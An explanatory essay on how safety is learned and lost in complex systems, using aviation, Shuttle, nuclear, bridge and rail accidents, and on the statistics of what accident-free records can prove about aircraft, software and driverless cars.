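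Aloha's maintenance was also poor. Its aircraft made about 50% more flights between heavy inspections than Boeing's recommended schedule allowed for, and fatigue in a pressurised fuselage depends mainly on the number of flights. Aloha inspected each aircraft every 15,000 flight hours, and Boeing advised every 20,000, but Aloha's flights averaged only 24 minutes, so its aircraft made about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed. A passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but told no one. The federal accident investigators' report, the NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, gives the probable cause as the airline's failure to detect the damage.

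Downer overstates his case if he means that nobody could have prevented the accident. But he is right that a false belief came before the careless inspections and made them look tolerable, which the official finding plays down. Everyone expected a failing fuselage skin to flap open safely and so reveal itself, so the industry left the thin skin out of its special inspection programme for ageing 737s. Several tests and the fleet's good safety record had seemed to confirm this belief.

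After the 1988 Aloha accident, the FAA proposed in 1989 that airlines replace certain parts of older Boeings at a fixed age or number of flights, regardless of what inspectors found. The work would begin with 115 aircraft and cost $142 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Orders Major Repairs for Nation’s Older Airliners*. The rules became final the next year. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) then required manufacturers to determine how long their maintenance plans could be relied on to prevent widespread fatigue. Werfelman (2011) traces that rule to the Aloha accident as well and reports deadlines of up to eleven years, which means some of the lessons of 1988 became compulsory more than three decades later.

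### Are some accidents inevitable?

Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, published in 1984, implies that some systems cannot be made safe through this kind of learning. These systems have both interactive complexity, meaning their parts can interact in unplanned ways, and tight coupling, meaning trouble spreads too fast for anyone to stop it. Perrow argued that in such systems small faults will sooner or later combine into a disaster, however good the management.

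His model case was the Three Mile Island accident, which Ohio University's *Book Review* describes step by step. Two cooling pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked and set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance two days before, and a repair tag hid one of the warning lights. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck there. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close, so the operators thought it was shut. All four failures happened within 13 seconds. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and a third of the reactor's coolant escaped.

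Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, the best-known members of the high-reliability school, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations. They concluded that organisations can run hazardous systems almost without accidents if they have the right habits. The habits Weick lists include a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to accept simple explanations, and deference to whoever knows most about the problem.

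Complex and tightly coupled industries don't have the most accidents, although Perrow's theory implies that they should. Leveson and colleagues point out that he put airliners and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous category and mining in a much safer one, although mining has a far worse record. Perrow admitted that he may have judged some industries' complexity partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular. His defenders can answer that by "normal" accidents he meant inevitable ones, not frequent ones. That answers the objection about accident rates but makes the theory very hard to test.

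High-reliability researchers have a similar problem, because they chose to study organisations that already had good records. To show that those organisations' habits made them safe, the researchers would need to find out how often organisations with the same habits have disasters.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tried to test both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Nobody had ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident, which seemed to favour the high-reliability school, so Sagan looked at near misses. He should find few serious ones, and organisations that learned from them, if that school was right, but many, including some caused by the safeguards themselves, if Perrow was right.

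He found many. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault instead set off the alarm ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The bomber had been watching the radar station as a backup in case communications failed. If it had hit the station, commanders might have mistaken the loss of both for a Soviet attack.

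Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. Leveson and colleagues answer that the same stories could show either that the military was lucky or that its defences worked. They are right that the absence of a disaster cannot show which explanation is correct. Still, Sagan's finding that backups created new dangers is hard to reconcile with the optimistic account, which counts redundancy among the strengths of reliable organisations.

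Accident rates depend mostly on which kind of accident a system tends to have. A freak combination of failures like the one at Three Mile Island will probably never happen again in the same form, so preventing it saves few lives. But a false belief about metal fatigue will keep causing crashes until someone corrects it. Airline flying became 39 times safer while aircraft grew more complex, which suggests that most airline accidents had causes that would have recurred.

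### What these methods need

Aviation's way of reducing accidents depends on conditions that another technology may or may not share:

- People must use the system very often, or its rare faults will stay hidden. Airlines now make nearly 39 million flights a year. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, the world had only about 400 working reactors, of many different designs.
- Failures must leave survivors and evidence. An FAA study of 1,036 accidents to large airliners between 1968 and 2007 classed 672 as survivable. Aloha's aircraft landed, so investigators could examine the torn joint. Downer thinks that if it had vanished at sea, other 737s would have failed in the same way.
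- People must report mistakes honestly, which they are unlikely to do if the person reading the report can punish them.
- Designs must stay stable for long enough that a lesson from one aircraft still applies to the next.
- Someone must have the power to ground the fleet, and be willing to use it. After the crash in 2000, regulators withdrew Concorde's certificate, and it stayed out of service for more than a year while engineers modified it. In 1987 the FAA could have ordered airlines to inspect every suspect joint on their 737s. It chose two, partly because of the amount of work that the rest would have involved.

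## Do good safety records last?

The precautions behind a good safety record cost money every year, and the better they work, the fewer accidents there are to justify the expense. If an inspection never finds anything, it seems safe to do it less often. A fault that has done no harm on twenty flights starts to look harmless. The engineers who remember why a rule exists retire, and their successors see mainly what it costs. Precautions can weaken this way for years before accidents increase.

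### The O-rings and the foam

NASA's Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke up on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Its boosters were built in sections, and rubber O-rings were meant to seal the joints against hot gas. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), any erosion of the rings violated the design. But when engineers first found some, they decided that the joint could tolerate it, and the Shuttle kept flying. From then on they took erosion as a sign that the joint was working as predicted, and they accepted more damage each time a Shuttle survived a worse case.

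In January 1985 a Shuttle took off after three unusually cold nights on the pad, and hot gas got past the first ring and reached the second. Engineers realised they needed to know how cold affected the rings, but the work had low priority because such weather seemed unlikely to return to Florida.

The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below that temperature. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The engineers had looked mainly at the flights with damage, but the full record supported their advice more strongly than the evidence they presented. The boosters' O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature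 made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". People repeatedly explain away a departure from the design until they see it as normal. In *System Effects*, she stresses that NASA's staff followed their procedures and believed the Shuttle was safe. A flight with little or no damage often followed one with damage, so the problem seemed to be under control. Later, damage became so common that staff no longer took it as a warning.

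The same thing happened with the insulating foam on the Shuttle's fuel tank. Pieces had broken off since the first flights, and NASA treated the damage to the heat-resistant tiles as routine maintenance. The most dangerous pieces came from a foam wedge near the front of the tank. Spaceflight Now reports that this wedge shed foam on 7 of the 72 missions with usable pictures. Nobody at NASA noticed two of those events at the time, according to Government Executive's *Warning Signals* (2004).

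In October 2002 a large piece from this wedge hit one of *Atlantis*'s boosters. Managers gave this case a lower status than earlier ones and put off the deadline for dealing with it until after *Columbia*'s next flight. On 16 January 2003 foam struck *Columbia*'s wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them because they believed foam could not do serious harm. The wing failed on re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. Investigators later fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

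The six earlier safe returns were much weaker evidence of safety than the managers thought. Even if one in seven such foam losses destroyed a Shuttle, six in a row would end safely about 40% of the time.

After *Challenger*, NASA created a new safety office, brought astronauts into management and promised to put safety before the schedule. But Vaughan notes that local safety staff still got their funding from the programmes they checked, and that later budget cuts undid other reforms. She says nobody can tell how much of the decline was ordinary forgetting.

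The NASA engineer Harry Jones puts less weight on NASA's culture in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. He argues that the Shuttle's design was too dangerous, with fragile tiles, a crew compartment beside the rockets and no means of escape. He is probably right that better habits could not have made it a safe vehicle. But engineers were already working on fixes for both the joints and the foam, so NASA could have prevented these two accidents by waiting for those fixes. The dangerous design also affects what the Shuttle can show about safety records, because its failure rate was never low, although managers thought it was after a run of successful flights.

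### Greasing a screw less often

Alaska Airlines Flight 261 is a better example of a precaution weakening over time. It crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The aircraft, one of the MD-80 family, used a long screw turning inside a nut to tilt its horizontal tailplane. The nut's thread had worn away because it had too little grease, and the pilots lost control.

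Sidney Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces how the airline greased the screw and checked it for wear less and less often.

| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

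After 1985 no single change lengthened either interval by more than about 60%, and the regulator accepted the longer gaps between wear checks. The airline could measure the money each change saved, but the added wear was harder to see because mechanics weren't required to record their measurements. In 1997 mechanics found that the play between nut and screw was exactly at the permitted limit. A later check found less play, and the aircraft went back into service with the same parts.

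Dekker's conclusion that "normal people doing normal work" caused the accident without breaking any rules is too generous, because the recovered screw showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled service. But the longer intervals made that lapse more dangerous. If mechanics miss one job, a part due for greasing every 350 hours goes 700 hours between greasings, while a part due every 2,550 hours goes 5,100.

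He also points out that the reporting schemes that have helped aviation learn from near misses have a weakness, because people report only what seems abnormal to them. By 1996 the rules allowed a gap of 9,000 hours between wear checks, so nobody had a reason to report it. Mechanics also didn't report that they often greased the screw at night, by feel, through openings barely large enough for one hand.

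### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed through 14,830 feet near Portland, Oregon. The panel, known as a door plug, filled the space for an exit the airline did not need. Eight people had minor injuries.

NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) reports that workers at Boeing's factory opened the plug in September 2023 to repair some rivets and closed it the next day without the four bolts that hold it in place. None of the specialists who were supposed to close door plugs was working at the time. Nobody had filled in the paperwork for opening the plug, so no inspector checked that it was properly closed. The plug then gradually moved upwards over about 150 flights.

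The mistake worries Downer because it was so simple. When an airliner fails because of the way it was made, the cause is usually something that engineers did not know, but they already knew that a door plug needs bolts. He suspects that Boeing's priorities have changed and cites the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as further signs, though he warns against drawing large conclusions from a small sample.

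The NTSB describes the faults in Boeing's process for removing parts as "repetitive and systemic", and says that the FAA failed to make the company correct them. This is stronger evidence that the manufacturer has declined than one forgotten set of bolts, which is weak evidence by itself. Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure* reports that the investigators want Boeing to redesign the plug and refit aircraft already in service, as well as train its workers better. Because nobody died, the accident is not included in the count of fatal accidents.

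### A bridge disaster every thirty years

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker pointed out that major bridge failures seemed to recur about every thirty years. The Dee bridge in England fell in 1847, the Tay bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows bridge, near Seattle, in 1940. In 1970 two box-girder bridges, built from hollow steel sections, collapsed during construction in Wales and Australia.

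Their explanation was that success encourages engineers to stretch a design. The first builders of a new type of bridge are cautious because they know how little they understand it. Later engineers make it longer or lighter, until an effect that used to be too small to matter brings a bridge down. Thirty years is also about the length of a career, so the engineers who stretch the design may never have learned what worried those who introduced it. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but the designers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge hung a very thin, narrow deck across 2,800 feet, and a moderate wind twisted it apart four months after it opened.

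The regular spacing of the collapses depends on which bridges Sibly and Walker chose. Their list leaves out other terrible collapses that would break the pattern, such as those at Angers in France in 1850, Ashtabula in Ohio in 1876 and Point Pleasant in West Virginia in 1967. The gaps between the collapses they list are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If failures came at random, with the same average gap, all four gaps would fall between 28 and 33 years only about once in 75,000 tries, but that calculation assumes that the bridges were chosen without regard to the dates.

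The next failure was due around 2000. London's Millennium footbridge swayed alarmingly when it opened that June, because its designers had not allowed for the way crowds fall into step with a moving deck. This fits Sibly and Walker's explanation well, but the bridge did not collapse and nobody was hurt. Two well-known collapses since then don't fit. The Minneapolis bridge that collapsed in 2007, killing 13 people, had steel plates that were too thin because of a mistake in the 1960s, and investigators of the Genoa collapse, which killed 43 people in 2018, focused on corrosion. The thirty-year cycle has therefore not been a reliable forecast, though Sibly and Walker's account of how engineers come to overreach is still plausible.

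### Measuring how organisations forget

Researchers have followed many organisations over time to try to find out whether they usually learn from failure and how long the lessons last, because individual disasters cannot show either.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, to estimate how an organisation's chance of failure on its next launch depended on its past successes and failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail again. After one year, they kept 89% of what they learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they learned from a success. If knowledge keeps fading at that rate, an organisation loses half of what it learned from a failure in six years. NASA would have kept about 14% of what it learned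 from *Challenger* by the time of *Columbia*, 17 years later.

Airlines seem to learn most when their accidents have varied causes. About 310 American airlines had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997, with an average rate of about four per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes behind an airline's earlier events went with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures. The number of earlier events had a much smaller effect. An airline's past three years predicted its rate slightly better than its whole history did, as one would expect if airlines forget old lessons.

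These estimates may partly result from the method used to produce them. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2016) tests the usual method on made-up data in which failures occur at random and nobody learns anything. The method almost always finds strong evidence of learning. Successes accumulate after each failure until the next one, so success appears to lead to failure, and failure to improvement. The paper then applies a better method to about 111,000 American liver transplants and finds no sign that hospitals learned from a patient's death. It names the rocket study and the airline research and warns that such results need care, but does not claim to refute them. The rocket figures are more vulnerable to this problem because they rest on lifetime totals. The airline research counted failures over a short, fixed period, which is close to the remedy the paper recommends.

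Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler's *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015) looks for a cycle instead. It develops the idea from the two Shuttle accidents and then tests it on drug companies. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. Afterwards, those 48 applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more about new clinical trials, until this caution faded. Patents and trials are only rough signs of what a company focuses on, but the result does not depend on the claim that failures make later failures less likely.

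Organisations also tend to overlook near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examines whether airlines can keep getting safer now that they have so few accidents. Airlines made changes after accidents, including those of other airlines, but they learned from near misses only where the danger was obvious (The Daily Universe, *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016). The near misses they ignored resembled the early foam losses, which also seemed harmless.

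### American roads in 2020 and 2021

A safety record can also get worse quickly. In 2020 the pandemic cut driving in the United States by about 11%, yet road deaths rose from 36,355 in 2019 to 39,007. In 2021 traffic largely returned and deaths reached 43,230. The death rate rose from 1.11 per 100 million miles in 2019 to 1.34 in 2020 and 1.38 in 2021, about the same as in 2007. At the 2019 rate, about 8,500 fewer people would have died in 2021.

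Cars and roads hardly changed in those two years, so the cause must be mostly how people drove and who was driving. Federal researchers found more speeding, less seat belt use, and more alcohol and drugs among drivers in serious crashes. Empty roads made speeding easier, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the rate stayed high after traffic came back and other countries had empty roads without the same result. In Great Britain, for example, deaths fell by about 17% in 2020, slightly less than traffic did.

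By 2025 the American road death rate was back to about its 2019 level, according to the government's early estimate. Reversing one year's rise took about five years. The rise was at least easy to detect, because more than 100 people die on American roads every day, so a change in the rate shows up within months.

### How long could a doubled accident rate go unnoticed?

Airlines have so few fatal accidents that a similar change would take much longer to detect. Suppose the true rate suddenly doubles from one fatal accident per five million flights, close to the world figure for 2025, to one per 2.5 million.

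After 50 million flights, the old rate would produce 10 accidents on average and the new rate 20, but chance makes both numbers vary. A cautious analyst might accept that the rate has risen only if the old rate would produce at least as many accidents as were observed less than 5% of the time. For 50 million flights, that means at least 16 accidents, and the doubled rate has an 84% chance of producing that many. For 25 million flights, it means at least 10, and the chance falls to 54%.

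The world's airlines make about 39 million flights a year, so they would reach 50 million in 15 months. A large airline with two million flights a year would need 25 years. In either case, the doubled rate would have caused about ten additional fatal accidents by then.

The calculation also overstates how easily a rise can be detected, because it assumes the analyst knows the old rate exactly. If the only evidence is an earlier period of 50 million flights with 10 accidents, even 20 accidents in the next 50 million would barely pass the same test. A rate that rose gradually over ten years, as the greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines did, would be even harder to detect.

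An organisation with a very good record therefore can't rely on accident counts to detect a decline in safety, and has to check the precautions themselves.

### Submarines and bullet trains

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme does this for submarines. On 10 April 1963 USS *Thresher* sank on a test dive with 129 people aboard, probably after a leaking pipe led to a loss of power. The Navy set up SUBSAFE within two months. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or bring the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. For each of these parts, builders must produce measurements or test results showing that it meets the requirements.

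Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe, whereas SUBSAFE puts the burden of proof on those who say a submarine is safe. The manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a requirement unless a separate technical authority agrees. Auditors inspect shipyards and submarines, and yearly training teaches the story of *Thresher* to people born after it sank.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has since lost only USS *Scorpion*, in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. The programme does not account for all of the improvement, since many of the earlier losses involved much cruder vessels. It also had a serious failure when it did not detect three decades of fraud in the kind of evidence it exists to guarantee. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist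 at a foundry in Tacoma falsified strength tests on more than 240 batches of steel for submarine hulls. No submarine sank, presumably because the hulls were stronger than they needed to be.

No passenger has died in a collision or derailment on Japan's high-speed railway, the Shinkansen, since it opened in 1964. Its designers achieved much of this by removing hazards at the start. The original lines have no level crossings and no slow trains, and automatic controls brake a train that goes too fast. No trains run from midnight to six, so maintenance crews have the track to themselves every night.

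West Japan Railway, which operates part of this network, also runs ordinary commuter lines. In April 2005 one of its commuter trains took a curve near Amagasaki at 116 km/h, where the limit was 70, and 107 people died. The driver was running late and feared a humiliating retraining course, and the curve had no automatic system to slow the train. The same company's perfect record on the Shinkansen suggests that track and controls explain more of that network's safety than company culture does.

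Even the Shinkansen has come close to losing its record. In December 2017, staff on a Shinkansen train noticed a burning smell and a strange noise, but the train kept running for about three hours. At Nagoya, inspectors found a crack most of the way through the steel frame that held a set of wheels. The manufacturer had ground the steel down to 4.7 mm in places, although the specification required at least 7 mm. Nobody was hurt, so the incident does not appear in the count of passenger deaths.

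## How much accident-free operation shows that a system is safe enough?

A system that has never had an accident may not have run long enough to have one. The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the *Challenger* disaster. If one flight in ten had been fatal on average, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 8% (0.9^24), so the clean record could not rule out a risk that high. Statisticians can calculate which accident rates a clean record does rule out, but the results are discouraging for very safe systems.

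### Three divided by n

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing in every unit of use, whether a flight, a mile or an hour, and no unit affects another. Its chance of completing n units without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is 0.0498, that chance falls to about 5% when pn reaches 3. After n units without a failure, 3/n is therefore the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of that record.

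For the Shuttle's 24 flights, the bound was about one loss in eight flights. For an airline that makes two million flights in a year without a fatal accident, the bound is one fatal accident per 670,000 flights. The world average is about one per 4.8 million, so an airline about seven times as dangerous as the average could still have a year without a fatal accident.

A perfect system would have the same clean record, so the bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. Nor does it mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because an assessor can only say that by starting with some view of the rate before counting the record. The multiplier of 3 applies to a record with no failures at 95% confidence. For the same record, it is 0.7 at 50% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. At 95% confidence, it rises to 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two.

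### A billion hours without a catastrophe

A safety-critical system would need to run for 3 billion hours without a failure to support a claim that it meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Daniels and Tudor's *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) reproduces the same figure from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The world's airlines together would take about 31 years to fly 3 billion hours, assuming an average flight lasts two and a half hours.

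The target is reasonable, even though nobody can show by flying that a new aircraft meets it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a system that just meets the target still has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many such systems.

### How many miles to match a human driver?

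In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, an American research institute, did the same calculation for driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, which is 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Fortune (2016) quotes Paddock as saying that no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles.

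A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. A car ten times as safe would pass about three times in four. The 275 million miles is therefore a minimum, likely to be enough only for a car much safer than a human driver. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far less safe cars would need to drive.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
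|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row is so large because a 20% improvement is hard to tell from luck. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better cars about 43. But a count of 43 typically varies by six or seven in either direction by chance, so the gap of 11 is only just large enough to pass a 95% test, and the better cars would fail it about half the time. Raising their chance of passing to 80% takes 11 billion miles. For an improvement of only 5%, the same chance of passing would take 215 billion.

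People quote both 5 billion and 11 billion miles as "the RAND figure" for a 20% improvement. Both are in RAND's April 2016 report, and they differ only in the better car's chance of passing the test, which is 50% at 5 billion miles and 80% at 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock's journal article, published that September, repeats the figures of 275 million, 8.8 billion and 5 billion miles.

All these figures are based on the assumptions that every mile carries the same independent risk, that the cars do not change during the test, and that the test miles resemble American driving as a whole. They are also based on a fixed, exactly known human death rate, although the rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that allowing for this would increase the miles required. The requirement also depends on the benchmark, and a car that had to match Great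 Britain's 2024 rate of 0.47 would need about 640 million miles without a death.

These waiting times are for a fleet of 100 cars. Companies now run far larger fleets, which can drive the miles needed in less time, though the number of miles is the same.

Injuries and crashes are common enough that we can measure their rates much sooner than the death rate, as the table shows. But using them to estimate deaths assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly, on average, as a human driver's. They could be more deadly or less. For example, a car that never speeds but sometimes fails to see a pedestrian could have few crashes but a high share of fatal ones.

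### Why testing could not establish the reliability of software

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate.

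Testing can be practical for programs that handle few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing could show that a program handling one input a day meets this standard. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can hardly run faster than real flight.

Some engineers hoped to shorten the wait by extrapolating. They would run a program until it failed, fix the fault, run it again, and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier NASA experiment. After programmers removed six faults from one program, its chance of failing on a given input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1%. Extrapolating from that trend, they would have to remove 23 faults to make the program safe enough. But finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years of testing, because each remaining fault causes failures less often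 than the one before.

Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testing first removes the faults that cause errors often, and the rest cause errors too rarely for anyone to find them all.

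Another hope was redundancy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the computer acts on the majority's answer. In theory, this works very well if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli add that testing can expose only frequent joint failures. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test would probably not reveal it, and engineers who then assumed independence could believe the system was a thousand times safer than it was.

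### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini's best-known result concerns an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t hours without failing. They represent this ignorance by treating every failure rate as equally plausible at the start. After t clean hours, high rates have become less plausible, in proportion to e^(−λt) for a rate of λ failures per hour. Averaging over all the rates gives the chance of surviving another s hours:

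t / (t + s)

An observer who knows only that a system has run for some time without an accident should give it an even chance of running that long again. After 1,000 accident-free hours, the chance of another 111 without an accident is 90%, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is only 9%. The observer would therefore need to see a billion accident-free hours before expecting even odds of a billion more.

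This is the 3/n rule in another form. Under the same starting assumption, the probability that the failure rate exceeds 3/t is 5%.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers always know something about a system before testing it, and ask how confident an observer would already have to be. In their example, a system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but testers have run it for only 1,000. Of the prior beliefs they examine that would justify accepting the system, even the weakest gives it a 46% chance of lasting the million hours, so the test adds almost nothing.

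A good record with the method used to build the system does not justify such a strong belief either. If a company's method has produced an extremely reliable system all ten times it was used, the same kind of reasoning gives the eleventh system an 11 in 12 chance of being extremely reliable, which is well short of the confidence people want in a flight-control system.

Littlewood and Strigini claimed that nobody could know that software was extremely reliable until it had seen a great deal of use. They did not claim that such software is impossible, and gave the example of American telephone exchanges, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service a year until a large outage in January 1990.

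Regulators had to certify systems anyway. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority had certified the Airbus A320 without being able to fully verify its software. British nuclear regulators were more cautious, and their guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however carefully its makers had built it. A tester can support that figure with 30,000 demands without a failure, but the plant then also needs protection that does not depend on the software.

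### Twenty years later

Littlewood and Strigini revisited the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They thought their basic message still held, but that the practical limits had moved because cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The results of such tests depend on the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer was right, so the main doubt was now about the accuracy of those tools rather than the number of tests.

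Meanwhile, the requirements had become stricter. The protection system for Sizewell B, a British reactor, was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, and a newer design at most once in a billion.

They said they had never proposed a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can justifiably claim, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though other writers had credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. They also wished they had said more about confidence. Careful design and checking are evidence that a program may have no dangerous faults, which is a different claim from saying it fails less than once in some number of hours.

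They were most disappointed by how little anyone had recorded about which engineering methods work. For example, mathematical proofs of software had become much more common, but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

### Does software have a failure rate at all?

Daniels and Tudor reject the calculation itself because it assumes that the chance of failure is the same each time, as with dice, which is often untrue of software. Their clearest example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run perfectly for 35,040 hours. The 3/n rule then gives a bound of one failure per 11,680 hours, but the program fails the next day. Running 35,040 copies for one hour each would produce the same total and be even less likely to reveal the fault.

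Software failures are usually treated as random because nobody knows when the input that triggers a fault will arrive, even though the program always fails on that input. This is reasonable for a car meeting unexpected traffic, but not for a fault triggered by a leap day, because a period without a leap day is not a fair sample of the program's working life.

Daniels and Tudor's objection means that 3/n can be too optimistic, which gives regulators even less reason to trust a clean record. They would rely instead on strict development standards and mathematical proof. They point out that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software written to the main aviation standard failed to implement its requirements.

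That figure is impressive, but it leaves out cases where the requirements themselves were wrong. Daniels and Tudor give the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example. The software followed its specification when it pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a faulty sensor. Their figure is therefore good evidence of reliability but much weaker evidence of safety. The industry also had to fly for three decades to obtain it, as Littlewood and Strigini would have predicted.

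### Starting from what an assessor can defend

A clean record justifies more confidence if the assessor already had good reason to trust the system. Bayesian inference, the standard method of updating beliefs with evidence, can combine the record with those earlier reasons. It normally requires a complete prior, which states how plausible the assessor finds every possible failure rate. Few people could defend such a prior in detail, and when a system has had no failures, the result can depend on those details.

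In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs instead of a full prior. The assessor then runs the ordinary Bayesian calculation on every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the worst result (*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 2025). In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this method to the same claim as the RAND study, that a driverless car is at least as safe as a human driver.

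1. The makers aim for a car 100 times as safe as a human driver, or 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal.
2. The assessor has no further beliefs about the failure rate, apart from a tiny minimum for accidents such as a burst tyre. The method therefore fills in the rest as unfavourably as it can. If the car meets the goal, it only just does so. If the car misses the goal, it is only just worse than a human driver, because that is the kind of unsafe car that test driving is least likely to expose.
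3. The cars drive 69 million miles without a death. The good car had a 99.2% chance of doing this, and the bad car had a 47% chance.
4. Multiplying by the starting beliefs gives 0.9 × 0.992 = 0.893 for the good car and 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.047 for the bad one. The good car's share of the total is 95%.

So an assessor who is already 90% sure needs 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure, but those miles raise the assessor's confidence by only five percentage points, to 95%. An assessor who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure.

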